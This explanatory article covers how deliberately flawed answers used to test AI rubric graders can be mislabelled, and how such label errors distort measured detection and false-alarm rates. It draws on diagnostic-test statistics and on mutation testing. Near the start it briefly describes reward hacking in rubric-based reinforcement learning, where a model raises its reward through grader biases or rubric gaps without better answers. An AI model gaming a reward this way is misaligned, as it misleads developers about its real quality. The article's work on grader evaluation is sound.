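# Checking that deliberately flawed answers are truly and unambiguously wrong

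## What a flawed-answer suite is and how its labels go wrong

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade the writing of another. Open-ended answers, such as advice to a patient or an explanation of a contract, have no key that a program can check them against, as multiple-choice answers do. Developers therefore write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, each of which the grading model usually judges met or not met. A language model that scores answers this way is called a rubric grader. In the medical benchmark HealthBench, every question has its own rubric, each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the positive points available (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026, *When Rubrics Fail*).

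The grader's score for open-ended writing can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this score as J = r + B + ε, where r is the quality the developer wants, B is the combined effect of the grader's biases (such as a preference for long or flattering answers), and ε is noise. Training pushes J up, and reward hacking occurs when J rises through B while r stays the same. Gaps in the rubric can cause similar problems. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a poor answer that received full reward because a model-written rubric lacked the one factual check that would have caught it. Developers therefore have good reason to test a grader before training on its scores, and the obvious test is to show it answers with known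 faults.

### How developers build the test

A flawed-answer suite is a set of deliberately flawed answers, all labelled wrong. The builder takes a supposedly good answer (the seed answer) and makes one edit meant to spoil it (the planted error). The grader then scores the answer before and after the edit. If the score drops, the grader has caught the error. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built an early suite of this kind in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*.

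Language models now do most of the editing. In Farrow and colleagues' pipeline, OpenAI's o3 writes the seed answer, and two models separately select the types of error that could be added to it. Another model inserts one error of a type that both selected. A program checks that the edit stays within set limits, and a further model checks that the intended error is present, that it could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still reads fluently. If an edit fails, the pipeline allows one more attempt before discarding it.

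A grader's detection rate is the share of answers labelled as wrong that it flags or marks down. A grader that marked down everything would score 100%, so suites also need clean controls, which are answers with no edit or a harmless one that the grader should leave alone. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable answers that the grader flags or marks down. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for testing model graders, generates both kinds of item from the same response. One rewrite reverses the correct verdict while keeping the topic and structure, and others change only the wording or layout.

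Both rates are calculated as if the labels were correct, so a bad label distorts them. The distortion can be large. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often adversarial answers could exploit model-written rubrics. The study kept the same 45 rubrics, attacking answers and grader scores, and changed only the configuration of the oracle, the component that verifies the outcome. The exploitation rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the configuration.

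### How a label fails

Some edits leave the answer correct. Suppose a seed answer recommends paracetamol for a fever, and the editing model, told to name a wrong drug, writes "acetaminophen", the American name for the same substance. An edit might also change the speed of light from 299,792 kilometres a second to "about 300,000", or start the natural numbers at 0 instead of 1, as many mathematicians do. Each result is a mislabelled negative, an acceptable answer that the suite counts as wrong. If a grader correctly leaves the score unchanged, the suite records a miss.

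Other claims have no settled answer. For example, a seed essay might blame the First World War chiefly on the alliance system, while the edited version blames it chiefly on German policy. Historians defend both views. An item is disputed when competent reviewers with the same evidence still disagree about it. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) distinguish a "mislabel", where the alternative answer is objectively better than the one the benchmark prefers, from a "subjective" item, where both answers are acceptable and the disagreement reflects a legitimate difference in standards. Changing the label fixes a mislabel but not a subjective item. Land and Bikel think a subjective item may still be useful as training data, where noise averages out over many examples, but it makes a poor test item.

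Some edited answers are wrong only by the rubric. Suppose a chemistry rubric has the criterion "gives the temperature in Celsius", and the edit changes 25 °C to 77 °F. The two temperatures are equal, so the edit adds no false statement, but the answer now fails a criterion. It would pass under another teacher's rubric. Other edits introduce a real error that the rubric doesn't cover. Suppose a rubric for a travel question awards points for the visa type, the fee and the application form, and the edit changes the required passport validity from six months to one. A traveller who relies on the answer may be turned away at the airport, but no criterion covers passport validity, so a grader that applies the rubric faithfully has no reason to deduct points.

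An error can also be real but not worth catching. Suppose an answer on poaching eggs says that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and the edit changes this to 101 °C. The new claim is false, but the error doesn't affect how the eggs turn out. Whether a grader should deduct for it depends on what the developer wants the grader to do. If a suite counts such slips the same as dangerous advice, its detection rate is hard to interpret.

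The last failure occurs when the seed answer is already wrong. For example, a question might ask for the total cost of an 80-dollar meal with a 15% tip. The seed answer gives a tip of 14 dollars and a total of 94, and an edit changes the total to 95. Both answers are wrong, so a grader that gives them the same low mark is correct. If the edit had instead changed the total to 92, it would have corrected the total, and the "flawed" answer would arguably be better than the seed.

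Doddapaneni and colleagues argue that the quality of the seed answer is not critical, because they look only at whether the score falls after the edit. This is reasonable if the seed's existing faults are unrelated to the planted one and the score has room to fall. Sometimes it has no room. Farrow and colleagues removed 64 questions from one of their benchmarks for this reason. They also did not verify that their seeds were free of clinical error. When they ran a search-based fact-checker over 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, it flagged the original text as unsupported in 55.3% of them. Some of those flags are surely mistakes, but nobody can say how many without independent verification.

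A difference in style can also make a pair's label unreliable. Land and Bikel describe items in RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, that pair a deliberately terse answer with a detailed one containing a planted error. These items are built so that the terse answer counts as the better one. But a reader might reasonably find the detailed answer more useful despite the error, so a preference for it doesn't necessarily show that the grader missed the error.

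Checking the edits with a second model removes some of these failures, but that model can also make mistakes. *MAWILE* (2026), a system for auditing model graders, lists errors and biases in both the model-written edits and their validators as limitations.

### Three questions under one label

Much of this trouble comes from using "wrong" to mean that a claim is false, that the error matters to the person relying on the answer, or that the particular rubric penalises it. Severity is how much an error matters, which is separate from whether there is an error. The invented examples differ on these three points as follows.

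| Edit | Is it false? | Does it matter? | Does the rubric penalise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol becomes acetaminophen | No | No | It should not |
| 25 °C becomes 77 °F | No | Rarely | Yes, under a Celsius criterion |
| Passport validity of six months becomes one | Yes | Yes | No, no criterion covers it |
| Boiling point of 100 °C becomes 101 | Yes | No | Only under a general accuracy criterion |
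| Alliances become German policy | Historians differ | In a history essay, yes | Only if the rubric names a cause |

Each column requires different evidence. A reference work or a calculation can often show that a claim is false. Judging severity requires someone who knows what the reader will do with the answer. Reading the rubric is enough to settle the last column if the rubric's wording is clear.

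Existing suites use different criteria for the label. Doddapaneni and colleagues kept an edit as valid only if their annotators thought it should cost the answer points. The reversing edits in *Judge Reliability Harness* may either violate the rubric or invert the true label, so an edit can qualify under either the first question or the third. Farrow and colleagues asked their clinical reviewers only about severity: "Could it change the diagnosis or management of the patient?" In one case, the editing model had attached an invented registry study to a correct statistic about hair transplants. Neither reviewer doubted that the study was invented, but they split over whether it would affect what the patient did. An observer who saw only the split vote might have mistaken a clear fabrication for a debatable one.

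### Why subtle errors are the hardest to label

The most useful planted errors are ones a grader could easily miss. Suppose an answer gives the height of Everest as 8,849 metres. Changing that to 2,849 makes an error that most graders with general knowledge should catch, so catching it reveals little about a grader. Changing it to 8,749 makes a much better test, because the number looks right but is a hundred metres out. A change to 8,848 is even harder to notice, but the answer can no longer be labelled clearly wrong, because atlases printed that figure for decades. Smaller edits are harder to detect, but they are also more likely to leave an answer that is acceptable because of rounding, an older measurement or a different convention.

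Gross errors are still somewhat useful. Farrow and colleagues describe a hundredfold overdose that left a rubric score practically unchanged, so even an obvious error can expose a gap in a rubric. But training with a grader that catches only gross errors will leave small ones unpunished.

Choosing items by difficulty makes the labelling problem worse. MedHallu, a set of paired correct and false medical answers, rates each false answer as easy, medium or hard by how many of three strong models failed to detect it. If an acceptable answer were mislabelled "false", good models would tend to accept it, and it would be rated hard. The models' responses alone are not enough to tell a mislabelled item from a hard one. Land and Bikel look for bad labels among items on which stronger models disagree with the reference more than weaker ones do. On GPQA Diamond, an expert-written science test, the same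 pattern also appeared where strong models seemed to have converged on a plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel therefore treat flagged items as candidates for review and do not relabel them automatically.

Farrow and colleagues' pipeline calls for errors that are consequential, inconspicuous and beyond dispute, which is hard to achieve with one small edit. The models that choose where to plant an error must skip marginal or ambiguous targets, such as a casual remark about drinking 6 to 8 glasses of water a day. The checking model must reject any edit that a reader could spot from the prose alone.

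### A changed blood-pressure target

Farrow and colleagues illustrate the threshold error, one of their error types, with advice to aim for a blood pressure below 130/80, which the planted error changes to 135/85.

The edited advice is false in the United States, but in Britain the answer depends on where the patient takes the reading. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the 2025 American guideline, gives a treatment goal below 130/80 for all adults, with additional considerations for people who are pregnant, need institutional care or have a limited life expectancy. NICE's *Hypertension in adults*, a summary from the body that writes England's clinical guidelines, sets the target for people under 80 at below 140/90 in the clinic and below 135/85 for readings at home or from a portable monitor. The figure meant as an error is therefore exactly the standard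 British home target. A British reviewer could even object to the seed answer, which is stricter than NICE advises for an ordinary patient. The British guidance is current, and the February 2026 entry in NICE's *Update information* adds advice on healthy living and mentions no change of target.

The edit matters because a patient who averages 132/82 is above one target and below the other, so a doctor might add a drug in the first case and leave the treatment alone in the second. Farrow and colleagues had two clinicians review each of nine threshold errors, and the clinicians answered yes to the management question in all 18 reviews. But an edit can change management and still be correct, as moving a patient from the American target to the British one would.

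Whether the grader should deduct points depends on the rubric. If a criterion is "states a target below 130/80", the grader should deduct points for 135/85. If it is "recommends a target from a recognised guideline", 135/85 is acceptable for readings taken at home. A rubric that covers only diet, exercise and regular monitoring provides no basis for a deduction. Across 228 threshold-error pairs on HealthBench, Farrow and colleagues found that both answers received the same rubric score 71.9% of the time. They interpret such ties as a blind spot, which is the natural interpretation when a number is wrong everywhere. But a tie could also be correct for 135/85 when no country or method of measurement is specified.

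A suite builder can repair the item by specifying in the question that the patient is an otherwise healthy 55-year-old in the United States, treated under the 2025 guideline. This makes 135/85 wrong without making the error easier to spot. The label then needs a date because targets change. The International Society of Hypertension's *ISH Hypertension news* (2026), for example, announced new global guidelines on 26 October with lower targets for more people. Alternatively, the builder can make a bigger edit and change the target in the flawed answer to 160/100. That is above the American goal and every numerical target in the NICE summary, so few reviewers would dispute the label, but a grader that catches 160/100 may still miss 135/85.

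## How mislabelled answers distort a grader's measured accuracy

A grader that accepts 135/85 as a home blood-pressure target may well be right, but a test suite that labels the answer wrong will count this as a mistake. A few such items can lower a good grader's score more than its actual mistakes do.

### The basic relation

Let e be the share of answers in a flawed-answer suite that are in fact acceptable. Let s be the share of the real errors that the grader flags, which is the detection rate the developer wants to know. Let f be the share of the mislabelled, acceptable answers that the grader flags. The suite counts every flag as a success, so the detection rate the developer observes is

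d = (1 − e)s + e·f

and solving for the true rate gives

s = (d − e·f) / (1 − e).

Subtracting s from both sides of the first equation gives d − s = e(f − s). The observed rate is therefore too low if the grader flags real errors more often than it flags the mislabelled answers, and too high if it flags real errors less often.

A perfect grader catches every real error (s = 1) and flags no acceptable answers (f = 0), so it scores 1 − e, where e is the fraction of bad labels. If 10% of the labels are bad, it scores 90%, while a grader that flags everything scores 100%. A score above 1 − e is therefore a warning sign. To reach 95% on this suite, a grader must flag at least half of the acceptable answers, even if it catches every real error.

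Clean controls expose a grader that flags everything, but a control is itself mislabelled if its seed answer was already wrong. Suppose 10% of the controls contain a real error, and a grader flags 90% of real errors and 2% of acceptable answers. Its measured false-alarm rate will be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 90% = 10.8% instead of 2%, and a developer may reject it as too strict. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study of chest scans for COVID-19 that may have had this problem. The scans cleared only 25% of the patients who had tested negative on a single swab. Swab tests can miss early infections, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real cases.

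### When most of the misses are label errors

Suppose a suite has 2,000 items and 5% are mislabelled (e = 0.05), so 1,900 contain real errors and 100 are acceptable. A very good grader flags 99% of the real errors (s = 0.99) and 2% of the acceptable answers (f = 0.02). It misses 19 real errors and correctly passes 98 acceptable answers, but all 117 are counted as misses. The measured miss rate is therefore 5.85%, when the true rate is 1%, and about 84% of the counted misses are label errors.

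This distortion gets worse as graders improve, because they miss fewer real errors while the number of label errors stays the same. A grader with s = 0.80 and the same f would miss 380 real errors, so label errors would make up only about a fifth of its reported misses. So a suite that worked well for weak graders may be useless for comparing strong ones.

Mislabelled answers can also make the worse of two graders score higher. In a set of 800 items with e = 0.125, 700 are really wrong and 100 are acceptable. Grader A has s = 0.95 and f = 0.02, so it flags 665 real errors and 2 acceptable answers, and scores 0.834. Grader B is worse on both measures, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.40, but it flags 630 real errors and 40 acceptable answers, and scores 0.838. B outscores A once e exceeds about 0.116, because its extra false alarms then outnumber its extra misses.

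The same thing can happen when researchers compare two screening tests. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* describes how misclassified patients can bias the two tests by different amounts, which makes the gap between them look larger or smaller than it is. Land and Bikel list planting errors among the ways of building language model benchmarks that produce wrong labels. Audits of released benchmarks can test whether correcting the labels reorders real leaderboards.

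The difference s − f is more informative than d. It is 0.93 for grader A and 0.50 for grader B. Overall accuracy can also hide a small difference. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had models judge one another's multiple-choice answers. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that combines text and images, GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict 70% of the time. It accepted 84.4% of correct answers but also 40.2% of incorrect ones.

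### Corrections from medical testing

Medical researchers worked out these corrections decades ago. They compare a new test with a reference standard, the best available method for deciding who has the disease, but the reference is sometimes wrong. They call the detection rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false-alarm rate "specificity".

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the formulas step by step. His equation for apparent sensitivity is the relation for d above, written in patient counts. He shows that his corrections match those Gart and Buck published in 1966. In his worked example, the reference standard labels 50 patients as diseased and 60 as healthy, and the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 0.76. If the reference has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, about 10 of the 50 patients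 labelled diseased are healthy, so e is about 0.2. The corrected sensitivity is 0.91.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the assumed accuracy of the reference. When Sherwin changes the assumed sensitivity to 0.75 and specificity to 0.90, the same data give a corrected value of 0.85. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, extend the method to cases where the experts who read the results also disagree. They applied it to recordings of brain activity, and the corrected specificity ranged from 64% to 81% depending on how accurate they assumed the reference to be.

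Researchers have begun to apply such corrections to language models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most pipelines either treat a judge's output as the truth or patch it with heuristics such as polling several prompts. It instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, which requires people to measure those rates by hand. Choi and colleagues calculated when using a judge would require fewer human labels than having people check a random sample of answers. The judge reduced the number of labels needed for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro.

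For a flawed-answer suite, the developer needs to know both e and f to work out s. If the developer knows only e, s could be anywhere between (d − e)/(1 − e) and d/(1 − e). For graders A and B, that range runs from about 81% to 95% or 96%, so the developer can't tell from the suite which is better.

The value of e also depends on how often the edits succeed, so it can be high even with a good checking model. Suppose the checker passes 95% of real errors and 10% of edits that leave the answer acceptable. If 95% of the attempted edits spoil the answer, about 0.6% of the suite is mislabelled. If the developer asks for subtler errors and only half of the edits succeed, the share rises to 9.5% with the same checker. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a medical version of this effect. The disease affected 10%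 of patients, and the labelling model found every case but also labelled 10% of healthy patients as having the disease. That gives 900 false cases for every 1,000 real ones, so a perfect diagnostic model appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%.

### Why acceptable edits attract more flags than clean controls

Mislabelled negatives differ from clean controls in ways that probably make a grader more likely to flag them, so f measured on the clean controls is probably the wrong value to use in the formula.

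A grader may flag an acceptable edit as an error partly because someone designed the edit to look wrong. Such edits often replace a common value with a less common one, such as the American blood-pressure target with the British one. The suite keeps only edits that a checking model judged to be wrong, so at least one model has already mistaken each acceptable edit for an error. The edit may also clash with the rest of the answer. If an answer says "paracetamol" in four places and "acetaminophen" in the fifth, a grader might flag the inconsistency even though both names are correct.

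If the developer counts any drop from the seed's score as a flag, random variation in the grader will cause some false alarms. Suppose the score changes in 40% of regrades of the same text, and falls as often as it rises. Then the false-alarm rate f is 20% even if the edit has no effect on the score.

Medical studies have a similar problem when they recruit patients and healthy controls separately. Pavlou and colleagues describe the controls in such studies as the "healthiest of the healthy". These controls make a test's specificity look better than it will be in practice. Untouched seed answers are likewise the easiest for a grader to avoid flagging as flawed.

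Measuring f on clean controls can hide a real difference between graders. Suppose grader B flags 5% of clean controls and 40% of acceptable edits. A developer who uses 5% in the formula gets s = (0.8375 − 0.125 × 0.05) / 0.875 = 0.95, but the true value is 0.90. Grader A's rate is also 0.95, so the correction makes the two graders look equally good at catching errors. A better way to measure f is to use edits that went through the same pipeline and that reviewers then found acceptable, but it is hard to get enough of them. If a grader flags 2 of 10 such answers, the 95% interval for f runs from about 3% to 56%.

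### When the editor and the grader share a mistake

Sherwin's correction assumes that the test and the reference make their mistakes independently. He considers this assumption reasonable when the two work by different mechanisms, as a blood test and a scan do. It is much less reasonable for two language models that were trained on similar text.

Suppose the editing model applies only the American blood-pressure target, so it labels 135/85 as an error even where British guidance makes it acceptable. The suite then records a success for a grader that makes the same mistake and a miss for one that correctly applies the British guidance. If two graders each catch 90% of real errors (s = 0.90) and 10% of the supposedly flawed answers are mislabelled (e = 0.10), the one that flags 2% of the mislabelled answers scores 81.2%, while the one that shares all of the editing model's mistakes scores 91%.

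Chavoshi and colleagues' simulation shows how much the overlap between labelling and diagnostic mistakes can affect measured accuracy. In one scenario, 30% of patients have the disease. The labelling model correctly classifies 90% of the diseased and 90% of the healthy, and the diagnostic model correctly classifies 80% of each, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Measured against the labels, its sensitivity is 61.8% if the two models' mistakes overlap as little as possible, about 68% if they are independent, and about 91% if they overlap as much as possible. (The paper prints 81.6% for the last case, which doesn't follow from its inputs.)

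Shared mistakes can also raise the score when the same model is both checker and grader. The checker will tend to reject real errors that it doesn't recognise, so those errors, which the grader would also have missed, never enter the suite. Pavlou and colleagues use the term incorporation bias for the general problem of letting the test under study help decide the right answers, and they say it leads to overestimates of accuracy.

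*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of how well models judge answers based on supplied documents, uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether each answer has adopted a planted false value. GPT-5.4 is also one of the three judges, along with Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The judges don't see the label, the original value or the planted one, so they can't copy the label, but GPT-5.4 could still misread the same sentence both when labelling and when judging. Such mistakes may be rare, because the labelling task is narrow and the labelling model sees a record of what changed.

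Asking the same model many times whether an answer is wrong adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open-weight models whether answers matched a reference answer, ten times per item, and collected 52,500 verdicts. On a set of 150 items, about half of which had correct answers, ten verdicts from one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A statistical model that assumed independence underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings. A developer who keeps only the edits that one model calls wrong ten times out of ten therefore learns little more than by asking once or twice. Verdicts from different models may be more independent, but Zhang and Martinez did not measure that.

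### Rechecking only the disagreements

Developers who suspect bad labels often send the grader's misses to an expert. This finds label errors efficiently, since they may make up most of the misses. But recalculating the grader's accuracy from the partly corrected labels causes problems.

Take 100 items, all labelled wrong, of which 10 are actually acceptable. The grader has s = 0.9 and f = 0.2.

| | Grader flags it | Grader accepts it | Total |
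|---|---|---|---|
| Really wrong | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Acceptable | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The grader is right about 81 + 8 = 89 items and agrees with the original labels on 83. An expert who never makes mistakes now reviews only the 17 answers that the grader accepted, confirms 9 as real misses and relabels 8 as acceptable. The grader now agrees with the labels on 91 items, so its measured accuracy is 0.91, although its true accuracy is 0.89. The expert did not review the two acceptable answers that the grader wrongly flagged, so they still count as successes. The grader's false-alarm rate, f, looks even better than it should, appearing to be zero when it is 20%, because the grader accepted all eight of the acceptable answers that the expert found.

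Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written by the US Food and Drug Administration for makers of medical tests, warns against it because a recheck can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so the apparent accuracy can only rise. The guidance notes that even settling disagreements by coin flip would raise it. In the example above, flipping a coin for each of the 17 disputed answers would give an average accuracy of 91.5%, slightly higher than with the perfect expert.

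The FDA gives an example with 220 patients. The new test and an imperfect reference agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. The nine disagreements are then rechecked with a better test, which shows that the new test was right in eight of them, and the apparent agreement rises to 99.5%. The new test is actually right about 212 patients, or 96.4%, because it and the old reference were both wrong about seven patients whom nobody rechecked. The effect on sensitivity is larger. After the revision, the new test appears to find 45 of 46 diseased patients (98%), but it really finds 44 of 51 (86%).

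Microbiologists argued about discrepant analysis for years. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, assessed it more favourably for new tests that catch infections the old reference misses. McAdam (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis*, used an invented example to show how much it could inflate a test's results. Hadgu (2000) agreed with McAdam in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the claim that the bias in specificity is too small to matter.

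Rechecking only the disagreements can bring measured accuracy closer to the true figure. In the 100-item example, it moves measured accuracy from 0.83 to 0.91, and the true value is 0.89. In a suite where every item is labelled "wrong", the original labels understate accuracy by e(1 − 2f) and the recheck overstates it by e·f, so the recheck is more accurate as long as f is below one third. But f is likely to be high when the editor and the grader share mistakes, and a developer who has rechecked only the disagreements cannot measure it. The recheck also inflates the scores of graders that flag too much the most, because the overstatement grows with f.

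The remedy is to check some of the agreements as well. The FDA's guidance allows the better test to be applied to all of the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, provided that the calculation accounts for the sampling. With 1,000 items in the same proportions as above, the expert would review all 170 disagreements and perhaps 200 of the 830 agreements. The sample should contain about five acceptable answers, each representing about four in the full set, which gives an estimate close to the true 20. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) note that several groups have proposed designs like this, but call for more research on whether they remove enough of the bias.

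Another option is to investigate the disagreements without changing the main accuracy figure. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, reported the findings of extra tests on the disputed samples but calculated the panel's performance from the original results.

### How many items an audit needs

To audit the labels, reviewers check a random sample of items and decide whether each answer is really wrong. If the true share of bad labels is e, the chance of finding none in n items is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 3/n. If reviewers find no bad labels, the limit is therefore about 5% for 60 items and 1% for 300. The upper end of the usual two-sided exact interval is higher, at about 3.7/n. If reviewers find one bad label, the one-sided limit rises to about 4.7/n.

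Small audits are therefore weak evidence even when they find no problems. Farrow and colleagues' two clinicians agreed that all nine of the threshold errors they reviewed could change a patient's management. Even if those nine were a random sample, the exact upper limit for the share of threshold errors that could not change management is 28%. Having both clinicians review each answer doesn't raise the sample size to 18.

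The right audit size depends on what the developer wants to learn. An audit of 30 items that found no bad labels would be enough to rule out the reversal between graders A and B, which requires e above 11.6%. It would be far too small to distinguish a grader that misses 1% of errors from one that misses 2%. For that, e has to be well below 1%, and bounding it at 0.1% takes about 3,000 items. Reviewing every reported miss may take less work, and it at least shows how many of the misses are real.

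A limit for the whole suite also doesn't apply to each part. If an audit of 300 items covers ten types of error equally, each type has only 30 items and a limit of about 10%. A developer who wants one overall figure should usually sample each group in proportion to its size. Choi and colleagues tested this by repeatedly estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 200 checked answers, grouped by the model's stated confidence. Taking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Proportional sampling cut it to 2.46.

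This assumes that the reviewers are right. If they recognise only 80% of the bad labels, an audit of n items that finds none gives an upper limit on e of 3/(0.8n), or 1.25% for 300 items. Choi and colleagues show that when the reviewers' reliability is unknown, one judgement per item is generally not enough to recover the true accuracy, and the developer needs repeated or adjudicated judgements. Where reviewers can't agree, the developer can count the disputed items both ways and report a range.

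### When the grader supplies the reward

Label errors do more damage when developers use the suite to improve the grader. Once a grader catches every real error, its score can rise above 1 − e only if it starts flagging acceptable answers. In the 2,000-item suite, 98 of the 117 reported misses are acceptable answers. A developer who adds all 117 to the grader's training data, or rewrites its instructions until it flags them, is mostly training it to penalise good answers.

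If that grader then gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each it flags, the average reward is 1 − f for acceptable answers and 1 − s for wrong ones. The difference, s − f, pushes the model towards acceptable answers. If the rates from the suite carry over to training, this difference is 0.93 under grader A and only 0.50 under grader B, even though B had the higher score.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, study the equivalent problem in mathematics, where a program checks the final answer. They cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers one such program rejected were correct, and explain that these rejections deprive the model of useful signal and slow its learning. They estimate the checker's error rates, partly by having a second model re-examine a random sample of rejected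 answers, and adjust the training to compensate, which improved results on small models.

Their basic method assumes that a checker is equally likely to reject any correct answer, although they also tested cases where this fails. A grader tuned on mislabelled negatives would instead penalise the same kinds of acceptable answer every time. A model trained against this grader could learn to avoid the word "acetaminophen", or to stop giving British patients the British target. The suite would not reveal the problem. If the tuned grader flagged all 100 acceptable answers and was no better at catching real errors, its measured detection rate would still rise from 94% to 99%.

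## Errors that a machine can prove: code and calculation

Developers can avoid many mislabelled negatives by building the suite from programs and calculations, where a computer can often show that an edit made the answer wrong. Suppose a seed answer contains a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the edit makes it skip the last item. On the list 2, 5, 9, the original returns 9 and the edited version returns 5. That list is a witness, a specific case that anyone can rerun to see the error. For a calculation, the witness is the recomputed value, such as 408 when the edited answer gives 17 × 24 as 418.

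A witness is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion, but on its own it shows only that the two versions differ. The edited version is wrong if the program is supposed to handle that input and the task requires the original output. Suppose the task is to list students in order of mark, with no rule for ties. An edit that swaps two students with equal marks will fail a test that compares the whole list, but the edited program is still correct.

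*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks engineers' proposed changes by writing tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new. Such a failure may reveal a bug, or the engineer may have changed the behaviour on purpose. The team asked engineers about 41 of these failures, and the engineers confirmed 8 as real faults. Someone building a flawed-answer suite starts from a program that is supposed to be right, which helps, but they still need a task description that specifies what the output should be.

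### Edits that change nothing

Software engineers have planted errors in programs for decades to find gaps in their tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes a small change to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and runs the program's tests on the altered version (the mutant). If a test fails, the mutant is "killed". If every test passes, the mutant survives, either because the tests have a gap or because the mutant does exactly what the original does. A mutant that does exactly what the original does is called an equivalent mutant, and in a suite of flawed answers it would be a correct answer labelled as wrong.

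Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, give a simple example of an equivalent mutant. A function returns `a` if `a > b` and otherwise returns `b`, and the mutant changes `>` to `>=`. When `a` and `b` are equal, the original returns `b` and the mutant returns `a`, which is the same number.

No general procedure can decide whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program. Suppose a program runs some computation and then prints "yes", and its mutant runs the same computation and then prints "no". The two are equivalent only if the computation runs forever, because then neither prints anything. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

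The proof rules out only a method that works for every program. A computer can still show that some edits are harmless, for example by compiling both versions and comparing the resulting files. Straubinger and colleagues found that this identified 16.7% of the equivalent mutants in a collection of Java mutants, or 41.5% if an optimiser simplified the files first. Such edits make good clean controls because they look like planted errors but provably don't change what the program does. Developers can also create such controls deliberately. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) pairs each of 332 correct programs with a mutant and with an equivalent version, made for instance by rewriting a "for" loop as a "while" loop.

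### How common equivalent mutants are

*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 4% to 39% for the share of mutants that are equivalent. The figure depends on the program, what makes the edits and which mutants the researchers count.

Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2025), in *LLMorpheus*, compared two ways of making mutants in 13 JavaScript packages. Their tool, LLMorpheus, asks a language model to replace a piece of code with a buggy version, while the established tool StrykerJS applies fixed rules. Two of the researchers independently classified up to 50 surviving mutants per package from each tool, then settled their disagreements. Of 517 LLMorpheus survivors, they judged 20% equivalent to the original code, 78% not equivalent and 2% unknown. Of 430 StrykerJS survivors, they judged 1% equivalent, 92% not equivalent and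 7% unknown. Among the survivors they examined, harmless edits were therefore far more common when a model was told to write buggy code than when fixed rules were applied.

The "unknown" mutants changed the program's behaviour, but the researchers couldn't tell whether its developers would have minded. In one example, the program logs a message as a warning instead of an error. More testing wouldn't settle such a case, because nobody wrote down what the program should do.

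The 20% figure also overstates how often LLMorpheus's edits are harmless. It covers only mutants that survived the tests, and a killed mutant can't be equivalent. It also gives small packages too much influence, and the packages varied from 1 equivalent mutant in 50 to 17 in 29. Weighting each package by its number of survivors lowers the figure to about 9% of survivors, or 4% of all the mutants. A developer who keeps every edit would therefore have a smaller share of bad labels than one who, hoping to find subtle errors, keeps only the edits that existing tests miss.

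As tests improve, a mutant that survives them is less likely to be a real error. Straubinger and colleagues studied 18,223 mutants that students wrote in Code Defenders, a teaching game in which some players plant errors and others write tests to catch them. Only about 5.75% were equivalent to the original code, but the students' many tests caught 91% of all the mutants, and equivalent ones made up roughly two-thirds of the rest.

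### Misjudging equivalence

Checking mutants by hand is slow. Straubinger and colleagues cite one study that needed 15 minutes per mutant and another that spent six person-months on 1,230 of them. At 15 minutes each, checking 1,000 edited programs would take 250 hours.

People also make mistakes. In Code Defenders, a player whose mutant has survived may have to write a test that kills it or concede that it is equivalent. Of 1,000 mutants that players conceded were equivalent, 658 were not. Some players may have conceded just to continue the game, so professional reviewers with more time would probably do better.

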